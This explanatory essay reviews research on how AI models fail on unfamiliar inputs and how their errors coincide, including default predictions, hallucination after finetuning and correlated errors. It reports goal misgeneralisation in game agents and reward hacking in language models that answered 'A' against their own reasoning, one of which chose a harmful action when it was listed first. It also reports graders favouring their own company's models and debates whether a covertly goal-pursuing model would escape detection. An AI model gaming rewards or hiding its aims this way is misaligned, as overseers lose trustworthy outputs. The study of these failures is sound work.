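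They also report two clear exceptions. The first is adversarial inputs, which are images altered slightly to fool the network. On altered digits, the outputs were further from the default than on ordinary digits, and the internal signals were stronger. The second exception came from a network that estimates age from face photographs. Blurring the photographs moved its estimates towards the default, as expected, but adding speckles moved them away, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

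### When each pattern holds

Rocha and colleagues accept both results but expect them in different settings. They expect straight-line growth when a network outputs an unbounded number and has no normalisation layers (layers that rescale the internal signals). They expect a default output when the input has very many dimensions and softmax or normalisation limits the network's output.

That division is useful, but the evidence only partly fits it. Although softmax caps probabilities at 1, the classifiers that Hein and colleagues tested still reached 99.9% confidence. Kang and colleagues found the same fading signals in networks with and without normalisation layers.

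A better guide may be whether the change to the input weakens or strengthens the network's internal signal. Multiplying an image's brightness by ten directly strengthens the signal, and an adversary searches for changes that strengthen it. Blurring or rotating an image usually weakens the signal. Results from the age estimator support this reading, since its internal signals shrank with blur and grew with speckles. But someone who installs a network in a new hospital may not know in advance whether the new scanner will weaken or strengthen the signal.

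Rocha and colleagues consider the default in some respects the more dangerous failure, because a plausible number in the middle of the range arouses less suspicion than an absurd one. They offer no measurements of this, but staff would soon notice an age estimator that returned 240 years, while one that returned 33 for every blurred face could go undetected for a long time.

How easily a classifier's default output can be mistaken for an informed prediction depends on how common each label was in training. With ten equally common classes, the default gives each class 10% confidence, which is easy to spot. If 98% of the training scans were healthy, the default is "healthy" with 98% confidence, which looks the same as a firm diagnosis.

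Developers can influence the default, because it depends on the loss they choose. Kang and colleagues set up a task in which a correct label on CIFAR-10 earned +1, a wrong one −4 and abstention 0. They trained a network to predict the reward for each option. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any given class is

$$0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$$

The default prediction is thus −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstention, so a network that falls back on it abstains. The network abstained more often as Kang and colleagues added noise to the images. An ordinary classifier did about as well on familiar images, but it had learned only to name classes and almost never abstained, so it received much less reward on unfamiliar ones. Kang and colleagues don't claim that their method is the best way to make a classifier abstain. It also works only if the input weakens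 the signal, so an adversarial image could defeat it.

### Defaults in language models

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, its basic training on text. Finetuning on a smaller set of examples then teaches it how to respond. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), which has the same first author as the 2023 paper, applies the idea of a default to finetuning.

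Some finetuning examples ask about things that the pretrained model never learned. On these, the model has no useful link between question and answer to build on. It can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions usually look like, which Kang and colleagues call an intelligent "blind guess". In symbols, this is the same kind of constant solution as before, but calculated only over the unfamiliar examples $D_{\text{unf}}$:

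$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_P \sum_{i \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

Here $s_i$ is the target answer, or the rule for rewarding answers, that the trainers supply for training example $i$. The hypothesis is that the model defaults to the same guess when a user asks about something unfamiliar.

Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in 2023. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with short answers. They varied only the answers attached to unfamiliar finetuning examples, or which examples got the label "I don't know".

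| Finetuning answers | What the model approached on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| MMLU, all four letters equally common | An even split over A, B, C and D |
| MMLU, unfamiliar examples half B and half C | Half B and half C |
| TriviaQA, always the true answer | Wrong answers |
| TriviaQA, "I don't know" on unfamiliar examples | "I don't know" |
| TriviaQA, equally many "I don't know" labels, not tied to familiarity | A mixture that did not depend on familiarity |

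On familiar questions, the MMLU models favoured the correct letter, including the one that defaulted to B and C on unfamiliar ones. That default is arbitrary in the sense of the previous section, because it has nothing to do with the questions. The last two rows show that the effect of "I don't know" labels depends on whether they are attached to things the model doesn't know, rather than on how many there are. Those things differ from one model to the next.

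The model in the third row learned to give false answers even though it saw only true ones in finetuning. If a model doesn't know the facts, a true answer teaches it only the general form of an answer, as with the birthdays in the first section.

Kang and colleagues' measure of unfamiliarity is rough. On MMLU, it is high whenever the pretrained model gave the correct answer a low probability, so it doesn't distinguish questions about which the model had learned something false from those about which it had learned nothing.

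The reward experiment shows how the default can switch from guessing to abstaining. This time the model learned by trial and error, with +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. A blind guess among four options earns an average of

$$\tfrac14 \times 2 + \tfrac34 \times (-3) = -1.75$$

In one version of the experiment, abstaining also lost 3 points. Guessing, which scored −1.75 on average, was then the better policy, and the model increasingly guessed at random as the questions became less familiar. In the other version, abstaining scored 0, so it was better than guessing, and the model increasingly abstained. The rewards used in training can therefore determine whether a model guesses or admits ignorance, even if its knowledge is the same.

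The same thing can happen to a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training so that people don't have to check each one. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct. The models gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general if all the unfamiliar examples in their training were correct, and low scores if all were incorrect.

High scores do more harm, because they reward the language model for making things up. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a cautious reward model on Llama 2 7B's own answers, because these were mostly wrong where its knowledge ran out. In biographies written after training with this reward model, 64% of the stated facts were true, compared with 53% with a reward model trained on another system's answers and 47% with ordinary finetuning. For plot summaries of books and films, the figures were 80%, 54% and 45%.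 When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an early puppet show, the model with ordinary finetuning invented a small yellow dog and its owner, while the one trained with the cautious reward model wrote a single vague sentence about puppets.

Llama 2 7B is old and small by today's standards. Later work supports parts of the account but does not repeat the whole experiment on a leading model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a model trained on computer-generated biographies. When asked about 16,000 people who were not in its training data, it gave wrong details, but with less confidence than it had about people it had seen. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that adding a few known facts late in finetuning reduces a model's tendency to make things up, which fits the idea that unfamiliar examples cause that tendency. Neither result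 shows the default response of a current chatbot, whose developers may have rewarded abstention in ways that Llama 2 7B's finetuning did not.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A system can also keep all its skill on unfamiliar inputs but use it to pursue the wrong goal. The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must dodge enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a program that learns from rewards, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

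In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had always earned the same reward, so the reward couldn't show which the agent had learned. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation. The agent still acts capably in the new setting, but it scores badly because it appears to pursue a different reward from the intended one. They contrast this with a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Goal misgeneralisation may be worse, because a capable agent can do more damage when pursuing the wrong goal.

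How often the agent gets the coin doesn't show which goal it has, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a normally trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent's behaviour after missing a coin was better evidence of its goal, because it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

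Langosco and colleagues give a formal test for whether a program like this has a goal. They compare the probability of its behaviour if it comes from a program pursuing some reward, $p_{\text{agt}}$, with the probability if it comes from an arbitrary program, $p_{\text{dev}}$. They count the behaviour as goal-directed if $p_{\text{agt}} > p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. The result depends on which rewards and programs one considers likely beforehand, and they calculated it only for a small grid world. In the video games, they inferred a plausible goal from what the agent did.

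An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the intended goal, as happened in another game used by Langosco and colleagues. The agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this behavior by counting the keys an agent carries, and finds that agents that did badly at opening chests were still capable enough to collect keys.

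More varied training can help a lot. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. Such a fix requires someone to notice beforehand that the coin is always at the right-hand end, and subtler coincidences may be hard to notice.

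Language models can fail in a similar way. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, trained models on multiple-choice mathematics problems whose correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the reward for a correct answer either by solving the problem or by choosing A. They tested the models on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1 8B chose A 94% of the time and got 31% right. After the same training with shuffled options, it chose A 26% of the time and got 82% right. Larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, but size alone did not predict which models would fail.

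Some models still worked out the correct number, which was listed beside another letter, and then answered A. For Qwen2.5 3B, a simple check for the right number in the reasoning found this in 19% of cases, while another language model acting as judge found it in 66%. The true rate is uncertain, but both figures were far higher than after training with shuffled options.

"A" is also the optimal constant solution for this training set, since always choosing it earns full reward. Unlike with the earlier defaults, the models here gave the constant answer even to problems they could solve, so a weak signal from the input can't fully explain it.

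The bias toward option A sometimes spread beyond mathematics. Mishra and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 1.5B a choice between a harmful action and honest work, and it chose the harmful action 84% of the time when that was option A and never when it was option B. They then trained the models for another 200 steps on mathematics problems with shuffled options. Some recovered on mathematics, but two versions of Qwen2.5 1.5B still chose A on about 84% of a small set of MMLU questions.

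## Whether wrong answers scatter or coincide

When two models both answer a question wrong, they pick the same wrong option much more often than they would if they guessed blindly wherever they lacked knowledge. Blind guesses would scatter across the three wrong options of a four-option question, so two models that both missed would pick the same one a third of the time.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison. It uses data from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on a shared set of multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's HELM supplied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, supplied those of 349 models to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to the questions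 both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance | Pairs above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 60% | 33% | 97.5% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% | 100% |

(Chance is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options.)

When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were related. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate and a shared base architecture about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even after accounting for these relationships. On HELM, the fitted formula predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if each is one standard deviation more accurate. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement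 that connects the two models, but such a close match suggests a connection.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions, including newer models such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

The 87% figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM, because Manrique and colleagues don't explain how they calculated theirs. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, it is automatically 100% when only one model fails. When two models guess blindly among three wrong options, the share is 100% if they match and 50% if they don't, which averages to 67%. The agreement expected by chance would then be well above a third, and 87% would be less remarkable than it sounds.

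### Questions about things that do not exist

Models might agree on a wrong answer to an exam question because they all learned the same falsehood. *Shared Imagination* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) removed that possibility by having models write questions about concepts they had just made up. One model invented a concept in, say, physics, wrote a four-option question about it and named one option as correct. Another model, which had not seen the concept before, then answered the question. Thirteen models from four families wrote 8,840 such questions on 17 college subjects.

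The questions were about invented concepts, so nobody could know the answers, and blind guessing would match the questioner's choice 25% of the time. The models matched it 54% of the time. In a second version, the questioner first wrote a textbook paragraph about its invented concept and based the question on that. Matches rose to 86%, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph. These percentages exclude questions that a model declined to answer. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered only 44% of the first kind of question but 87% of the second.

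Zhou and colleagues looked for simple clues that might explain the matches. In the paragraph-based questions, the "correct" option was often the longest, more than half the time for most of the questioning models, but always choosing the longest would fall well short of 86%. They also measured which option was the most probable reply under four open models given the question without the list of options. On the first kind of question, that option was the questioner's choice only 32% to 34% of the time. The researchers also tried 340 of the questions themselves. They found some clues but did much worse than the models.

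The order of the options was also a clue. Zhou and colleagues normally shuffled the options, but when they kept the questioner's original order, matches generally rose, by as much as 10 points when a model answered its own questions.

So the models were picking up clues subtler than length, probably in how the options relate to each other. GPT-NeoX 20B, a fairly large model from before ChatGPT, could not do this, but small recent models could, even without finetuning.

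The experiment is limited as evidence about ordinary mistakes because a model wrote every question. It may have left traces of its own habits that a similar model can recognise, whereas human examiners leave different traces. The result does show that two models can agree closely on something neither knows anything about.

### What else could make models agree

On human-written questions, models may agree on wrong answers because some wrong options are tempting. Examiners choose these options to catch people with a common misunderstanding, so students who share it will also pick the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues compare the models with random choice rather than with students, so their figures don't show that models agree more than people would.

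Shared training data probably contributes, since most developers use much of the same public text. The extra agreement between models from one company fits this explanation, though such models share much besides data. Manrique and colleagues found that, on Colombian law, models of similar ability gave more similar answers than models from the same provider. Claude Opus 4.5's answers, for example, were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. But this comparison counted correct answers as well as wrong ones, and accurate models agree partly because they are both right.

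Models might also agree because they share a default, such as option A, when they have no better basis for choosing. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) gives evidence against this as the main cause. Bradley removed the passages from nine three-option questions about short texts and asked GPT-4o each question 1,200 times, with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model chose the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, wherever it appeared in the list. Its preferences among positions were much weaker. It also strongly favoured some options when the question was removed and only the options were left.

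Models can also seem to share a wrong answer because the answer key is mistaken. Among 37 models tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, Bradley found seven questions on which at least 36 gave the same answer and were marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

Errors in the answer key could exaggerate the finding that better models agree more when they are wrong. For example, an exam of 1,000 questions might have 20 errors in its key, and all models might give the true answers to those 20. If two weak models are both marked wrong on 400 questions, including those 20, and guess among three wrong options on the rest, they agree on the 20 and about 127 others, or 37% of the 400. If two strong models are both marked wrong on only 40 questions and guess in the same way, they agree on the 20 and about 7 others, or 67% of the 40, even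 though real mistakes coincide a third of the time in both pairs.

But errors in the answer key can't explain most of the agreement. All 37 models missed 160 of the MMLU-Pro questions, and Bradley reports that the keyed answer is usually correct and unique. If the models had guessed blindly on these 160, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. The actual share varied by question, spread fairly evenly between that level and 100%, where every model gives the same wrong answer.

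### Why a majority vote can fail

A common way to improve reliability is to ask several models and take the most popular answer. If each of 15 models were right 75% of the time, and their errors were independent, a majority would be right on 98% of questions. On the Colombian questions, the models' average accuracy was about 75%, but the vote got only 84.3% right. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%.

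Some questions are hard for every model, which would lower the vote's accuracy even if the wrong answers scattered. Accuracy falls further when models agree on a wrong option. Suppose 6 of the 15 models are right. The correct answer wins if the other 9 split evenly over the three wrong options, giving each 3 votes, but loses 9 to 6 if they all choose the same one.

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. That is too strong, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, and someone who didn't know which model was best would have gained from it. They also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the models collectively "know" the answers. But with 15 blind guessers and four options, at least one is right with probability

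$$1 - 0.75^{15} \approx 98.7\%$$

So the 98.4% gives no evidence of hidden collective knowledge.

Models can also fail together without sharing a false belief, as some of the hardest questions show. Two asked about a government resolution that the researchers had not supplied, and more votes would not make up for the missing document. Another depended on a court ruling issued after the models were trained. On two others, the right option was "both" or "none", and every model picked something more specific.

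Shared errors also distort evaluation when one model grades another. A grader that makes a mistake will mark the same mistake as correct in another model's answer. Kim and colleagues found that graders on HELM gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the grader's own company.

They also simulated twenty firms hiring for the same job. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were random. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap measures how much the models agree, not how often they are unfair.

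### Asking one model many times

All this concerns different models. A single model may also vary between runs, and statisticians have an old method for separating that variation from consistent error. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high has a bias. One that is right on average but gives a different reading each time has variance. For squared errors, the two add up exactly:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

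Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this to language models. To do so for a multiple-choice question, write each answer as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. Let $y$ be the list for the correct answer, $f$ the list from one run and $\bar f$ the average over many runs. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2 = \lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert f-\bar f\rVert^2$$

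where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over runs and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ means the sum of the squared entries. The first term on the right is the squared bias, and the second is the variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues add up the variances, add up the errors, and then divide.

Suppose A is correct, and a model answers B in 75% of runs and C and D in 12.5% each. Every run is wrong and has an error of 2, namely 1 for the missing A and 1 for the option chosen instead. The average list is (0, 0.75, 0.125, 0.125), so the squared bias is

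$$1^2 + 0.75^2 + 0.125^2 + 0.125^2 \approx 1.59$$

That leaves 0.41 for the variance, which is 20% of the error. The table compares this with three other patterns.

| Answers over many runs (A is correct) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| B 75%, C and D 12.5% each | 2 | 1.59 | 0.41 | 20% |
| All four equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
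| A 90%, B 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The model in the last row is right nine times out of ten, but its error-incoherence is the highest in the table because its rare mistakes differ from what it usually does. High error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model is erratic overall.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, all of which write out reasoning before they answer. The tasks included MMLU, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), software repairs scored by automatic tests, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being switched off. The researchers collected at least 30 samples per question. They used a decomposition based on cross-entropy for the main multiple-choice results, and report the same pattern with the squared version above.

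On MMLU and GPQA, the 30 samples came from three runs with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. The choice of worked examples shouldn't change the answer, so the variance mixes dispersion with arbitrariness. *The "Hot Mess" paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues more broadly that the single measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

The most consistent result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or, in the software tasks, with the number of actions. Longer reasoning usually goes with harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question, splitting each question's samples at the median length. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

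*Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* does not dispute that correlation but questions whether it reveals anything about the models. On many questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them. Longer samples would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering. The experiment doesn't rule this out, and Hägele and colleagues say they did not investigate the mechanism.

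Error-incoherence did not change consistently with model size. In the Qwen3 family, error-incoherence on MMLU fell with size on the easiest questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest, though the rise was noisy. Total error fell with size in every group of questions, but on the hardest ones the consistent part of the error fell faster than the variable part. Error-incoherence followed a similar pattern in the Gemma 3 family, while Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions.

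Errors in the answer key might explain some of this. Hägele and colleagues assume there are none, so when a model reliably gives a correct answer that the key marks wrong, their calculation counts it as bias. On easy questions, a large model makes few real mistakes, so errors in the key would account for much of its measured error. Its errors would then look more consistent than a small model's.

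Hägele and colleagues also trained very small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias again fell faster than variance. The researchers ran these networks at temperature 0 and measured variance across 4,096 starting points, not across repeated runs from the same point.

Hägele and colleagues collected 320 samples per question from o4-mini on GPQA and averaged them in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as theory predicts, while the bias stayed the same. The usefulness of averaging therefore depends on the kind of error a model makes. For the model in the table that is right 90% of the time, a majority of 11 runs is almost always right. For the one that answers B 75% of the time, the majority settles on B and is more consistently wrong than a single run. Giving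 the models a larger reasoning budget also reduced error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4.

### Whether the measure bears on misalignment

Hägele and colleagues expect that when much more capable systems fail at hard tasks, the failures will more often resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. They make an exception for badly chosen training objectives, because a more capable model follows its objective more exactly, and bias could then come to dominate its errors.

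In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the study's results don't support this conclusion and wouldn't have supported the opposite one either. He argues that the paper switches between its technical measure of incoherence and the word's ordinary meaning. By the technical measure, a broken model that gives the same answer to everything is perfectly coherent. He also distinguishes errors that come from a model's lack of ability from errors that come from its inclinations. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about a chemical fact has a bias, but that doesn't mean it is pursuing a goal.

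He also objects that error-incoherence measures variance's share of the error, not the error's size. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has extremely high error-incoherence, and he asks why that should reassure anyone that the model won't pursue a harmful goal.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that it would be a much better position. If such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, the goal would differ between copies and change over time. He agreed about the broken model. He also argued that companies work to reduce total error without trying to change how it divides into bias and variance, and that measured trends are a better guide to future systems than thought experiments.

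In the comments on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, another member of the team conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. They also agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing term, because the study measured only whether errors are consistent across samples, not how many errors a model makes or whether those within one transcript are related. The team revised its blog post, and *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence" where its earlier abstract used "incoherence".

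The critics seem right about the inference. Most of the tasks measure ability, and a consistent mistake in chemistry is weak evidence about goals. Sohl-Dickstein points out that a model secretly working towards its own ends would count as biased, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. But if the model behaved well throughout testing, it would produce no errors of either kind, and the measure would not detect its aim. The criticism does not affect the study's narrower result that, on these tasks, a considerable part of the error comes from answers that the same model would not always repeat.

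### How both findings can be true

It may seem odd that different models make the same mistakes when a single model doesn't always repeat its own. The arithmetic allows it. Suppose that, whenever a model is wrong, it draws its answer from one distribution that all models share, with 75% on B and 12.5% each on C and D. Two models that are both wrong then agree with probability

$$0.75^2 + 0.125^2 + 0.125^2 \approx 59\%$$

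This is close to the 60% that Kim and colleagues found on HELM. Each model's wrong answers would still vary between runs, since two wrong runs of the same model would also agree only 59% of the time.

But the same 59% could arise in other ways. Perhaps each model gives the same wrong answer every time it is asked, with 75% of models answering B, 12.5% C and 12.5% D. Or perhaps all models give the same wrong answer as each other on 39% of the questions and scatter at random on the rest. Measuring agreement with one answer from each model can't distinguish these possibilities.

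Some pairs of real models agree almost always and others hardly more than chance, so the models don't all share one distribution. They also differ in how much their own answers vary from sample to sample. GPT-4o repeated the same wrong answer over 99% of the time on some of Bradley's questions. Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every sample when Hägele and colleagues asked it about being disconnected, though they picked that example for its unusually high variance.

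Another difference between the two kinds of study is that Kim and colleagues look only at wrong answers, whereas variance includes switching between a wrong answer and the right one. If a model gives the correct answer, A, in half its runs and a wrong answer, B, in the other half, its error-incoherence is 50%, even though its wrong answers always coincide.

Asking many models the same questions many times each could show how much of the agreement comes from a shared distribution. If, on each question, two wrong answers from one model matched no more often than wrong answers from two different models, a second model would catch few mistakes that another run of the first would miss. If wrong answers from one model matched much more often, each model would tend to repeat its own wrong answers, and asking a different model would catch more mistakes than asking the same one again.

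## How language models choose in moral dilemmas and near-ties

When a question has no answer key, we can't count a model's mistakes, but we can still check whether its choices are consistent with each other. How consistent they should be depends on why the question is open.

### Why a question may have no settled answer

If two patients have exactly equal claims to a kidney, a hospital can pick either one, or draw lots if fairness requires an equal chance.

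Ruth and Omar's case is probably not a tie, since the extra month of life for Ruth wouldn't settle it for most people. The philosopher Ruth Chang, who has built a theory around such cases, distinguishes incommensurable values from incomparable ones. Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, as with years of life gained and years spent waiting, and incomparable if no comparison between them holds. Values without a common unit can still be compared, since 40 years of life clearly outweigh one day of waiting.

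In Chang's best-known example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other. They aren't equally creative either, because a slightly more creative Mozart still wouldn't clearly surpass Michelangelo. But Chang argues that they are comparable. Mozart is plainly more creative than a terrible painter, and if that painter improved in small steps until he matched Michelangelo, it is hard to believe that one step would make him impossible to compare with Mozart. She concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must stand in some further relation, which she calls being "on a par". Other philosophers, including John Broome, think it may be vague which of the two is better.

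In Chang's view, someone who faces options on a par can commit to one of them, and the commitment then gives them a reason to stick with it. Without that reason, they can make a series of choices that each seem acceptable but together leave them worse off. For example, someone torn between two job offers might give up the first, which includes a small bonus, for the second, and then swap back after the bonus has expired.

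A sensible chooser would also look for a third option. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) added two options to each of 307 two-option dilemmas, a compromise and a more radical rethinking of the problem. People chose one of the added options about 60% of the time, whether a person or GPT-5 had written them. Fifteen language models chose one 41% of the time when a person had written them and 82% of the time when GPT-5 had. The human-written and GPT-5-written options were for different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole gap.

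A question can also be open because people disagree, even if each of them is sure of their answer. Someone deciding for others then needs more than their own ranking of the options. A reasonable adviser would say that people disagree, explain why, and leave the decision to whoever has the authority to make it or to a procedure that the people affected accept.

The order in which someone lists the patients is not a reason to choose one over another in any of these cases. Letting the order decide is harmless only in some true ties.

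### Whether a model's choices fit a ranking

Anyone who ranks wrongs from worst to mildest must choose transitively, meaning that if x is worse than y and y is worse than z, then x is worse than z. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether five models choose this way. They used one-sentence violations of seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one set, a woman swerves her car to run over a squirrel (physical care), and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team (loyalty).

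The violations came in six blocks, from severe to mild, and the seven violations in each block made 21 pairs. For each pair, the model had to say which situation was morally worse, answering only "1" or "2". The researchers presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token instead of sampling answers, so a single query gave the exact chance of each choice.

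| Model | Fits one ranking | Fits it decisively | Fits a mixture of rankings | Blocks unaffected by order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 |
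| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

A set fits one ranking if, in every pair, the model calls the higher-ranked violation worse with a probability of at least 50%. It fits decisively if that probability is always at least 90%. A set fits a mixture if the model could be drawing a complete ranking at random for each answer. A set can fit one ranking without fitting a mixture. For example, a model might always call x worse than y, and y worse than z, but call x worse than z only half the time. This fits the ranking x, y, z, but no mixture, because every ranking that the model could be drawing puts x above z.

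Coin flips would almost never pass the first test. There are $2^{21}$ ways to settle 21 pairs, and only $7!$ of them correspond to a ranking:

$$\frac{7!}{2^{21}} = \frac{5{,}040}{2{,}097{,}152} \approx 0.24\%$$

Sixty sets of coin flips would contain 0.14 successes on average. There were 36, so the models' leanings on different pairs were clearly not independent coin flips.

### Rankings without values

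The models may not have been ranking the violations by how wrong they are, because a rule with no moral content can do just as well. Suppose the researchers keep the seven violations in a fixed list and always present the one nearer the top as Situation 1. A model that always answers "1" would then reproduce the list as a perfect ranking, with complete confidence, and pass all three tests. If the researchers reversed each pair, the ranking would reverse too.

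If a model's verdict on a pair changes when the two sentences trade places, it has chosen the same position both times. In five of the 30 blocks, this happened on at least 17 of the 21 pairs. The rankings from the two orders disagree on 20 pairs in Grok's first block, one Gemini block and one Llama 4 block, and on 17 and 18 pairs in two other blocks. These five blocks account for 10 of the 36 successes in the table.

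Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of the 30 blocks. In three of those 26, only two neighbouring violations swapped places. Of the four unaffected blocks, only two, both from GPT-5.2, gave the same complete ranking in both orders. The other two gave no complete ranking in either order, and failed in the same way both times.

Even that doesn't show that a model is weighing moral values. A model that always chose the longer sentence would give the same perfect ranking regardless of the order within each pair. Wasson and colleagues point out that a transitive pattern is necessary for weighing values but doesn't prove it. They also note that people rated the physical-care violation as more severe than the loyalty violation in every block. A model that ranked physical care above loyalty might therefore be responding to severity rather than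 to the principles.

A model that gives 51% to x over y, 51% to y over z and 51% to z over x has no ranking, but it is nearly indifferent among all three, and a chooser facing a three-way tie could reasonably behave that way. The same cycle at 95% would be much harder to defend.

Researchers often average a model's answers over many prompts, which can hide the problem. After Wasson and colleagues averaged the 12 probabilities for each pair, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people do. For three of them, the averaged ranking matches no individual set. The paper reports this for all four, but its detailed results show that GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is the one it gave in both orders of the fourth block.

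Averaging can nevertheless recover something real. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, splits a pair of answers into a stance and a pull from the format. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a model chooses an option when it comes first, and $p_2$ the probability when it comes second. Then

$$\text{stance} = p_1 + p_2 - 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{pull} = p_1 - p_2$$

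With $p_1 = 0.95$ and $p_2 = 0.15$, the stance is 0.10 and the pull is 0.80. The average probability is 55%, which correctly shows a weak leaning towards the option. But a user who asks only once gets an answer that depends mostly on which option came first.

### Whether reasoning removes the effect

Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off in all five models because they could not read the probabilities of a choice after reasoning. They leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more orderly.

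Huang tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families in 23 settings, ranging from no reasoning before answering to the maximum, and collected about 1.35 million answers to 20 moral dilemmas. Huang asked the models both whether they approved of a course of action and whether they opposed it, varied whether "yes" or "no" came first, and in some versions replaced those words with neutral labels such as A and B. In every setting, at least one irrelevant feature measurably affected the answers.

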